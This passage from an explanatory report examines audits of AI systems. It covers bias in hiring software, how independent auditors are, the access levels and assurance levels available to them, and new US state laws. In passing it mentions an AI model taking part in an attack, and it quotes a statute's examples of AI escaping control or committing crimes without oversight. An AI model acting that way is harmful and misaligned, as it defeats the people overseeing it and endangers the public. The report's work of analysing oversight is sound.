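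Recruiters may also copy the software's bias. A separate team, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people in the United States and 1,526 usable hiring decisions. For each decision, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with similar qualifications. The fifth was unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations, so they could control the bias. For high-status jobs, such as construction manager, the results were:

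| Recommendations shown | Chance that a participant chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 25% |
| Severely biased against white candidates | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them. For high-status jobs, severe AI bias against white candidates lowered these participants' chance of choosing mostly white candidates by 45 percentage points.

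Professionals would probably go along with biased advice less readily than the experiment's participants did. The participants came from an online panel, and the candidates were similarly qualified, so following the AI didn't mean choosing a worse one. A recruiter might resist if the software rejected an obviously better candidate.

Professionals did not do much better in a European experiment. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, asked 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or loan. The staff followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. Their pay depended on how well their chosen applicants performed, which gave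 them a reason to follow the AI's advice. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences.

Evidence from real recruiters is more positive. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. The AI alone produced the least gender-balanced lists of candidates, recruiters alone did better, and recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions before searching for more candidates did best. The recruiters chose when to consult the AI, so the vacancies handled in each way may have differed. They also had two advantages over the people in the experiments. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photographs and gender, and recruiters could add people the AI had missed.

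These results suggest that how an employer organises the work affects whether human review helps. An auditor would need to measure selection rates both after the software's recommendation and after the recruiter's decision, rather than assume the recruiter had corrected the difference.

### Changes after the audit

An audit of a hosted language model can become outdated when the provider changes the model. Changes in the applicant pool can also make an unchanged hiring model less fair.

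Suppose a model recommends 70% of experienced applicants and 30% of recent graduates. In the year of the audit, three-quarters of group B's applicants are experienced, so the model recommends 60% of the group. It also recommends 60% of group A, so the impact ratio is 1.0. The employer then advertises at a new university, and the next year three-quarters of group B's applicants are recent graduates. The unchanged model now recommends only 40% of group B. If nothing has changed for group A, the ratio falls to 0.67.

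The pymetrics auditors, Wilson and colleagues, said their findings applied only to the summer of 2020. The later study also cannot show how the product works today, because its data end in December 2022. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment on the study, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

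HR Dive also reported Bana's advice that employers let a random subset of applicants through the first stage, whatever the software recommends, and see how they fare. Bana recommends repeating this regularly because the work is probably changing faster than the algorithm. This takes interview time, and a small employer might wait years for a useful sample. But it would provide evidence of whether the people the software rejects could have done the job, which neither the 2020 audit nor the 2026 study had.

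## Who may audit, and who checks the auditors?

The university researchers who audited pymetrics in 2020 were paid by the company and worked from a sample it supplied. Employers covered by New York's law also hire their own auditors. An auditor who depends on a company for both fees and evidence has a reason to be lenient, and may not see enough evidence to judge the company more strictly.

### When the audited company pays

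Results can be distorted even if every auditor is honest. If five firms sell bias audits and differ in how they treat small groups and missing data, an employer can ask all five about their methods and hire the one likely to report the highest impact ratios. Over time, the stricter firms lose business. A fixed fee does not solve this, because the auditor still wants the employer to come back next year.

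Credit ratings provide some evidence that fees matter. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

Reforms of financial auditing have mostly not changed this arrangement. In 2002 the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a body that decides who may audit public companies and that investigates and fines auditors. Three former heads of the US financial markets regulator also wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors, so they tested one.

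### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting industrial plants to have a yearly environmental audit. An outside auditor measures the plant's pollution in three seasons and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict because audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

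But the plants chose the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly placed 233 plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

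- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not dismiss the auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

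The researchers scored accuracy by comparing the two readings of each pollutant:

error = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

Under the old rules, auditors systematically reported too little pollution. On average, their readings were 0.3 standard deviations below the back-checks. If the standard deviation was 100 units, for example, an auditor would report 90 units of a pollutant when the back-check found 120. In 29% of cases, auditors reported a reading as within the legal limit when it was above it. Many of these false readings were just under the limit.

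The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest firms.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

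However, the new rules did not lead more plants to submit an audit. In the second year, 30% of the plants under the new rules and 36% of the others submitted none, a difference that could be due to chance. Better auditors cannot help when companies avoid being audited, and that avoidance may be the larger problem in New York.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, a plant could secretly pay its auditor for a good report, and auditors who weren't randomly assigned to plants could still win work by being known as lenient. They also have some evidence, though not from a randomized comparison, that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own.

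### Would the same reforms work for AI audits?

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries, but much of the package would suit bias audits. A city could charge employers a fee, assign the auditors itself and have a second auditor recalculate a random 20% of the published results. If an auditor falsified five reports, the second auditor would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of checking at least one of them.

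Back-checks might work better for impact ratios than for pollution. Smoke and waste water vary from day to day, but two auditors who apply the same method to the same hiring records should get identical ratios. A back-check would quickly expose randomly generated scores like those in some New York audits, but it would not reveal that the employer had removed records before either auditor saw them.

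Compliance audits are harder to check this way. Two competent auditors can disagree about whether a procedure for examining training data is adequate, so a regulator would have no correct answer to compare their findings with. The regulator could still have a second auditor confirm that the first had read the logs and interviewed the staff.

Random assignment also needs enough competent auditors to choose from. A few firms dominate New York's published audits, and auditing some systems requires specialist knowledge. A regulator could limit the draw to qualified firms, but it would first have to decide which firms were qualified.

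The most important difference may be the consequences of the audit. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, so an accurate report gave the plant a strong reason to pollute less. New York sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer there has less reason to want a false report, but also less reason to act when an audit finds bias.

### What each kind of access allows

Changing who pays auditors would not give them better evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside assessors get evidence from developers of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models no more than about a year behind the best. Developers that let outsiders see confidential information typically negotiate a separate contract each time, and the public rarely sees the terms. The developer can strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it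 covers and what the assessors may publish.

The cost of running tests can make an auditor dependent on the company it audits. METR, an independent evaluator, used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models to investigate an attack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI provided the access for free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

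What an auditor can conclude depends on the type of access:

| Access | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | How the system treats those test cases | Why it does so, and whether employers use the same version |
| Documentary | Policies, test reports, minutes | What the company has decided and says it has done | Whether the documents are true and complete |
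| Gray-box | Some of the system's internal workings, with samples of logs and records | Whether the company's own tests can be repeated, and whether staff followed the rules in the sampled cases | Problems outside the sample |
| Full | The whole system, its training data and logs, and any member of staff | Often what caused a fault, and who missed it | Tampering with the records themselves |

If a vendor's résumé-scoring software began marking women down after an update, an auditor with black-box access could measure the gap with a paired test. An auditor with only documents might learn only that the vendor's policy is to retest the software after every update. An auditor with full access could discover that staff skipped the test, find which training data had changed, and retrain the model without those data to see whether the gap closed.

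Auditors with full access still need black-box testing, because nobody can predict how a large language model will score a particular résumé by reading its code. Full access and black-box testing work best together, as in the pymetrics audit.

Companies have good reasons to restrict auditors' access, including trade secrets, security and the privacy of the people in their data. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing solutions from other industries. When one company considers buying another, for example, a separate team may examine confidential files in a closed environment. AI auditors could likewise work on the company's premises or on monitored laptops, with penalties for leaks.

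If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors may do. That seems right, because a company with something to hide would otherwise do better by refusing than by cooperating.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit report is more useful if readers know how thorough the auditor was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

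| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor does | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Tests one system from outside, including with some safety filters off; reads selected documents; interviews key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Repeats some of the company's tests; reads records of decisions; interviews staff across departments; checks that the tested model is the one in use | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
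| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Has full access to all models, monitors them continuously and can examine any decision | Tampering with the monitoring, collusion between several parties |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Adds tamper-evident logs, tests of the hardware and unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

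An assurance level describes how confident the auditor is in the audit's conclusions, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

The independence requirements also become stricter with each level. At level 1, auditors must disclose conflicts of interest. At level 2, they must also have other sources of income and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. At level 3, the audited company can no longer pay for the audit, and an oversight body can inspect it.

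In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. They recommended level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced. Companies could keep paying their own auditors for now under this plan, but the group called for urgent work on alternatives. They also wanted an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees US financial auditors, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations could gain work from the proposal.

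The levels apply to companies that develop frontier models, not to employers that use them. They cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. They were not designed for bias audits, and fairness is not a separate category, though a biased résumé score might count as unintended behaviour.

An audit report on hiring software might state that the vendor chose the data and that the auditor did not check them against the original records. Applicants and employers would learn more from that than from an announcement that the software had "passed".

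### California's register and its approved auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws about AI auditors. AB 1405 sets basic rules for people who sell certain audits, and SB 813 lets the state officially recognise auditors with proven expertise. Both use the term "covered AI audit", which Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) summarises as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law.

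That definition fits a compliance audit better than a bias audit. Someone hired to check whether an employer keeps data from automated hiring systems for four years, as California requires, would probably be doing a covered audit. It is less clear whether calculating impact ratios alone would count.

#### AB 1405

The state's Government Operations Agency must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets several conditions for independence:

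- Auditors may not have a financial, business or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A reasonable fee for the audit does not count as such an interest.
- They may not audit their own work, such as a system they helped to design.
- Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the audited company while they are working on the audit.
- Individuals who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months may not take part.

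An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company being audited for 12 months after the audit. The final law does not include that waiting period.

The agency registers auditors without examining them. Applicants list their certifications and describe their methods, and the agency publishes this information with a notice that it does not endorse the auditors. If it receives a report of misconduct, the agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

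The law does not provide for routine checks of auditors' work, so enforcement will depend heavily on complaints, as it has in New York. Outsiders may have little basis for a complaint, because the auditor must give the report only to the audited company. The auditor's employees are better placed to notice misconduct, and the law protects them from retaliation if they report it. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years, which would let an investigator redo the work.

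#### SB 813

SB 813 gives the same agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for approving "independent verification organisations". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, employs people with enough technical expertise and manages conflicts of interest. It must also write procedures for suspending approval, for example after a misleading audit report or a security lapse.

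An approved organisation may charge a reasonable market rate to the company it assesses, but the payment must not depend on the results. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report but does not stop a company from choosing a lenient auditor or rehiring one that has pleased it.

The law does not require audits. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. This could encourage companies to commission audits voluntarily.

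#### The arguments over the two laws

Newsom said recent incidents had shown that AI needs "meaningful safeguards to protect the public", according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). BABL AI, whose chief executive testified on an earlier version of AB 1405, argued that clear criteria for independence and professional conduct would strengthen trust in audits. BABL AI sells audits, so it would also benefit if rules kept out less careful competitors. OpenAI supported both laws.

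The Business Software Alliance (2026), the main trade association for business software, whose members include OpenAI, objected in a letter about SB 813 that California would develop its own criteria while international bodies were still writing theirs. One international committee has already published more than 20 AI standards. If California's criteria differed from the international ones, a vendor that sells the same product everywhere might need different audits in different places, and buyers could struggle to compare the results.

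The final law partly addresses this concern. The agency must align its criteria with existing audit standards "to the extent practicable", and try to avoid duplication by accepting audits done for similar requirements elsewhere. The association replies that this wording does not guarantee alignment. The agency has yet to write the criteria that will determine whether the standards diverge.

The association also considers the law premature, because California has not decided which uses of AI need an outside audit. But New York required audits before setting standards for auditors, and the results were poor, so setting standards first seems better, provided they are demanding. The association's criticism of the standards themselves is stronger. SB 813 sets no minimum experience for auditors and does not require applicants to have their methods independently validated, so a state designation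 could make a weak auditor look credible.

The association instead recommends risk management programmes and impact assessments. Companies usually carry these out themselves, so they do not give outsiders an independent check.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require yearly third-party audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

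The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the results. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety.

The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published in part. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These rules would give the auditor good access to documents, but the audit provisions do not explicitly require the auditor to test a model.

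The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's safety requirements, explains any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The report must also list the people who did the audit, their methods and any conflicts of interest. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Much of the audit concerns rules the developer writes for itself. The law requires each developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. An auditor can report that a developer ignored its own threshold for withholding a dangerous model, but the law does not set that threshold. A developer with a demanding framework could therefore get a worse report than one that promised little.

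"Catastrophic risk" here means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI helping with weapons such as biological or nuclear ones, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A developer could pass this audit with a model that consistently gives older applicants lower scores. An employer that uses the model for hiring would still need a bias audit of its own system.

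### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The accord originally had no deadlines. At a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the companies agreed that by 31 December each would form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. They face no penalty for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

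The companies are to hire their auditors in December, but the standards for the companies' controls and the board reviews are not due until January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). An auditor can start by learning how a company works, but will need the standards before deciding whether the company's controls are good enough.

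## Who sees the results, and can they use them?

Different readers usually get different versions of the same audit, and the people least connected to the company tend to get the least detail. Under the new California and Illinois laws, for example, the company gets the full audit report but has to publish only a summary and a redacted copy.

| Reader | What they usually get | What they could decide with it |
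|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Full findings, with the cases that failed | What to repair and retest |
| Executives and boards | A summary of the main risks | Whether to launch, delay or withdraw the system |
| Business customers | A certificate, or the vendor's own fact sheet | Whether to buy, and what to demand in the contract |
| Regulators | The full report if they can demand it, otherwise whatever is public | Whether to investigate |
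| Affected people | A notice that software was involved, sometimes with an explanation | Whether to ask for a human review, complain or sue |
| The public | A statistical table, a system card or a press release | Whether to press the company or the government for changes |

### Inside the company

An engineer can see from an impact ratio of 0.72 that something is wrong with a hiring model. To fix the model, the engineer also needs the applications it scored badly, the model version that produced the scores, and the code for the test.

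Executives and directors often make decisions from a summary, which can leave out the details they most need. "Moderate bias risk, repairs under way" could describe a ratio of 0.78 for a job with 40 applicants or a ratio of 0.50 in the product's most common use. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving boards and executives the full report and publishing only a summary or redacted copy. Few directors would read the full report, but they could check the summary against it.

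### Customers, regulators and applicants

An employer that buys hiring software may see only a statement that the vendor tests for bias. The employer can learn little about its own jobs from even an accurate statement, since pymetrics' results varied so much from one position to another. In *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026), the law firm CDF Labor Law advises employers to negotiate rights to their applicant data, the software's scores and any bias-test results before signing a contract. An employer could calculate its own impact ratios from the scores and applicants' group labels.

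Regulators can often demand more than customers can, but a regulator that waits for complaints may never learn that a report exists.

Rejected applicants get the least information, and a full statistical report would not necessarily help them. A woman who learns that the software's impact ratio for women is 0.70 still doesn't know whether it would have accepted her if she were a man. To decide what to do next, she needs to know which tool assessed her, what part it played and where to complain. From October 2027, Connecticut employers will have to disclose a tool's purpose, trade name, data categories and assessment methods, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The trade name could be especially useful because people rejected by different employers could use it to discover that the same software assessed them.

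### Why companies hold results back

Companies have several reasons for secrecy, and some justify withholding much more than others:

- Trade secrets: a competitor could copy a model from its code, but not from a table of selection rates. This is a good reason to withhold the code and a poor one to withhold the table.
- Security: if a report reveals that repeating phrases from the job advertisement raises a score, applicants will do it. The company can usually publish the finding once it has fixed the fault.
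- Privacy: if three people over 60 applied for a named job and the report gives their selection rate as 0%, anyone who knows that a neighbour of that age applied also knows the result. Auditors can hide figures for tiny groups, but those groups then disappear from the audit.
- Lawsuits: besides giving rejected applicants evidence of a disparity, a report can show that the company knew about it and did nothing.
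- Legal privilege: US law lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer from the other side in a lawsuit, if their purpose was to get legal advice. This can cover a bias test.

Brundage and colleagues accept that many details about AI systems should stay confidential. They propose that independent auditors examine those details and publish their conclusions. These conclusions help only readers who have good reason to trust the auditor.

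### Mobley v. Workday

The lawsuit against Workday, the hiring software vendor, shows how much information a company can withhold from the people suing it. Derek Mobley says employers that used Workday's tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a federal court in California provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

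The applicants need much the same evidence as a bias auditor to support their case against Workday. They asked for Workday's bias tests and its customers' applicant records, but Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests on 29 May 2026.

Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the bias tests were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice and the company had not given the data to a regulator. The applicants objected that privilege protects conversations with lawyers, not facts, and that data scientists had written the test code. According to the law firm Houston Harbaugh in *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, the court answered that raw applicant data are not privileged, but a lawyer's choices about which data to compile and how to analyse them are, because they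 can reveal the lawyer's thinking.

The applicants also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by publishing an "AI Fact Sheet" that mentions its bias testing. The judge disagreed because Workday had disclosed only that the tests existed, and had done so outside the lawsuit. District Judge Rita Lin let the decision stand in June. A vendor can therefore advertise that it tests for bias and still withhold the results from people who say the product harmed them, so customers have reason to give such advertising little weight.

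The judge resolved the dispute over applicant records based on Workday's contracts, which make each customer the owner of its data. She found that Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. But some of the employers the applicants had subpoenaed had told them to ask Workday instead, and the judge encouraged the two sides to find a solution. She did order Workday to hand over federal reports on its own workforce, because it uses the same tools for its own hiring and the reports bear on what it knew about possible disparities.

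On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to reject nationwide classes for claims about race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny reports its main arguments:

- There is no evidence that the disputed features ever scored or screened most of the 15,000 people.
- The applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data they had obtained did not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
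- Applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

The comparison between employers is a serious problem for the applicants. If people get the same treatment with and without the software, their experiences can't show what the software did. The other two arguments depend partly on missing records, because without scores and ages for each job, the applicants would struggle to prove age discrimination even if it had happened. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

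The case has also widened the legal risk for vendors. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that in June Judge Lin let claims under California law go ahead. She ruled that a vendor can be directly liable for screening it does on an employer's behalf, whether or not the employer is liable too.

The privilege ruling could make audits less useful. Houston Harbaugh, which defends employers, recommends that other companies that want to keep their tests private copy Workday, which restricted the test data, code and results to people who needed them to give legal advice. If a company followed that strictly, the engineers who could fix a fault might not see the evidence of it. The ruling also gives companies a reason not to share results with a regulator, since not sharing them helped Workday's case.

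### When testing helps the defence

California's employment rules create the opposite incentive because they treat bias testing, or the lack of it, as evidence in discrimination cases. Under the California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025), either side can use this evidence, which includes the "quality, efficacy, recency, and scope" of the testing, its results and the employer's response. An employer would therefore get little help from an old audit of a different version of the system, or from a good audit whose findings it ignored.

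California's rules on AI bias in employment do not require an audit, but David Walton, a lawyer who advises employers, calls them "kind of a backdoor way of mandating a bias audit" in Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits* (2025). They also require employers to keep data on each applicant's race, sex and national origin, unless another law forbids it. That should help auditors, although the list omits age and disability.

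Connecticut has taken a similar approach since October 2026. Mills reports that the state's civil rights commission may consider bias testing but does not have to, and that testing doesn't protect an employer from liability.

An employer that tells a court its tests found no bias risks losing legal privilege over them and having to produce the underlying data. Houston Harbaugh therefore advises companies to keep tests done for legal advice separate from tests done for compliance. A company could use the private test to find and fix faults before the compliance test, which would benefit applicants. It could also hide a bad private result and rely on a narrower test that it expects to pass.

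### What companies choose to publish

A company can publicise an audit's conclusion more widely than the audit's limits. In January 2021, HireVue, which sells video interview software, announced that an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing had found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. HireVue also said in the announcement that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, read the audit report and responded in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (2021). The audit had examined one use, a ready-made assessment for people early in their careers, and had not covered the facial analysis that critics objected to most. People had to accept restrictions on how they used the report before they could download it.

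The audit may have been sound within its scope, but readers of the announcement could easily have concluded that the auditors had cleared all of HireVue's products, and few were likely to seek out the report.

METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic also withheld a great deal, but it disclosed the omissions. The report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, assessed the pace of AI research, not the treatment of people, so it was not a bias audit. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

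Outsiders cannot check METR's estimate, but they know who made it and that important evidence is missing. METR said publicly that an earlier Anthropic risk report had understated the acceleration, so it was evidently free to criticise the company. A bias auditor could publish on similar terms, stating its conclusions in its own words and noting wherever the vendor had removed something.

### Can readers understand the figures?

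In September 2026, *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues) tested whether people without technical training could use the detailed results on a fairness dashboard. The researchers recruited 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers online and showed them the dashboard's results for an algorithm that suggests job vacancies. The researchers had invented the algorithm's 10,000 candidates and built in biases by age, gender and language fluency, so they could check the participants' answers.

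For each group of candidates, the dashboard showed four measures:

- the difference between the group's rate of suggestions and the average rate
- the group's impact ratio
- how often similar candidates got the same result
- how often the result would change if only a trait such as gender changed

It combined these into an overall fairness score, and participants could change each measure's weight. After a tutorial, they spent about 17 minutes on three tasks, including finding the group that fared worst on a characteristic they chose.

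Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women", and 14 were wrong. People who took longer were more likely to succeed. Scores on a separate test of understanding did not predict who found the bias, probably because the dashboard displayed the worst-scoring groups prominently.

The median understanding score was low, at 40% before the tasks and 43% afterwards, and HR employees did no better than job seekers. Most of the marks depended on understanding the dashboard's own combined score, so the results don't measure how well people would understand a simple table of selection rates.

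Participants' confidence in their understanding correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Confidence correlated more strongly with prior familiarity with fairness metrics (0.51), but that familiarity had little or no relationship with test scores. An HR manager who has seen impact ratios before may therefore feel qualified to approve a system without understanding its results.

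Even specialists can misstate what an impact ratio means. Verheyden and colleagues write in their discussion that a high ratio is a sign of unfairness, although by their own definition a low ratio is.

The participants were paid volunteers who used the tool once, with invented data and nothing at stake. People who worked with real results every month might learn more, or might only become more confident. Verheyden and colleagues suggest adding short questions to these tools, such as whether the fairness score would rise or fall if one group's results got worse. An employer could use such questions before letting someone approve hiring software.

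### Does publication change systems?

In *Gender Shades* (2018), a well-known audit of face analysis, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and named the companies when they published the results. All three products made by far the most errors on women with darker skin, while none had an error rate above 0.8% for men with lighter skin.

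Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested or named.

| Company | Named in 2018? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first test | Same group, August 2018 | All faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
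| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three companies named in the original audit released new versions of their products within seven months, and error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, the group that had fared worst. The unnamed companies' products still had error rates for darker-skinned women close to those the original audit had found in the named companies' products.

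The publicity plausibly caused much of this improvement, but the comparison can't prove it. The first audit didn't test Amazon's or Kairos's products, so they may also have improved, from an even worse start. Face analysis was advancing quickly in general, and IBM said it had begun work on its new version months before the results came out. The companies could also have tuned their products to this kind of photograph. A stronger study would test ten products, publish the results for five chosen at random and then retest all ten.

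Whatever caused the changes, the follow-up was valuable because it tested IBM's new version independently. It found an error rate of 17% for darker-skinned women, while IBM had reported about 3.5% from its own test, which used different photographs and settings.

Publishing audit results may have less effect on hiring software than on the face products. Anyone could buy access to the face products and run the same photographs through them, and a wrong answer was obvious. An outsider usually can't submit thousands of applications to an employer's system, and even when the disparity is large, people can still argue about whether the job's requirements justify it.

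### What a usable report contains

Most readers need the same basic facts before they can act on an audit. The entries below are for an imaginary program that scores job applications.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Release 4.2, with the name and version of the language model it uses |
| Dates | Applications from January to June 2026; findings lapse if the vendor changes the model |
| Data source | 18,400 real applications to six employers; the vendor supplied them, and the auditor checked 200 against the originals |
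| Missing data | Race unknown for 31% of applicants, of whom the software recommended 44% |
| Results for each use | Selection rates and impact ratios for each type of job, at the cut-off the employers use |
| Unmet criteria | The vendor did not retest after its March update, and has promised to do so by September |
| Archive | A permanent web address, with earlier reports still available |

The expiry condition comes from Brundage and colleagues, who propose that findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. A customer could write this condition into its contract and require a new audit when the vendor changes the model. A permanent archive would save others the hundreds of hours researchers spent looking for New York's audits, and let them check whether a fault in one year's report reappears in the next.

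Companies will probably resist publishing unmet criteria more than any other audit result, because a plaintiff's lawyer can quote them. But if a report omits them, a customer can't distinguish a vendor with a known fault and a repair date from one whose auditor never looked for faults.

Applicants also need a one-page version. Instead of the impact ratio, it could give the numbers behind it, for example that the software recommended 60 of every 100 white applicants and 42 of every 100 Black applicants for warehouse jobs. Below that, it could name the tool and someone who can review a rejection.

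## Does sharing audit results build trust?

A misleading one-page audit summary might persuade a job applicant to trust an employer's hiring software as effectively as a clear one. Her trust alone therefore can't show that publishing the audit did any good, because it also matters whether the software deserves that trust.

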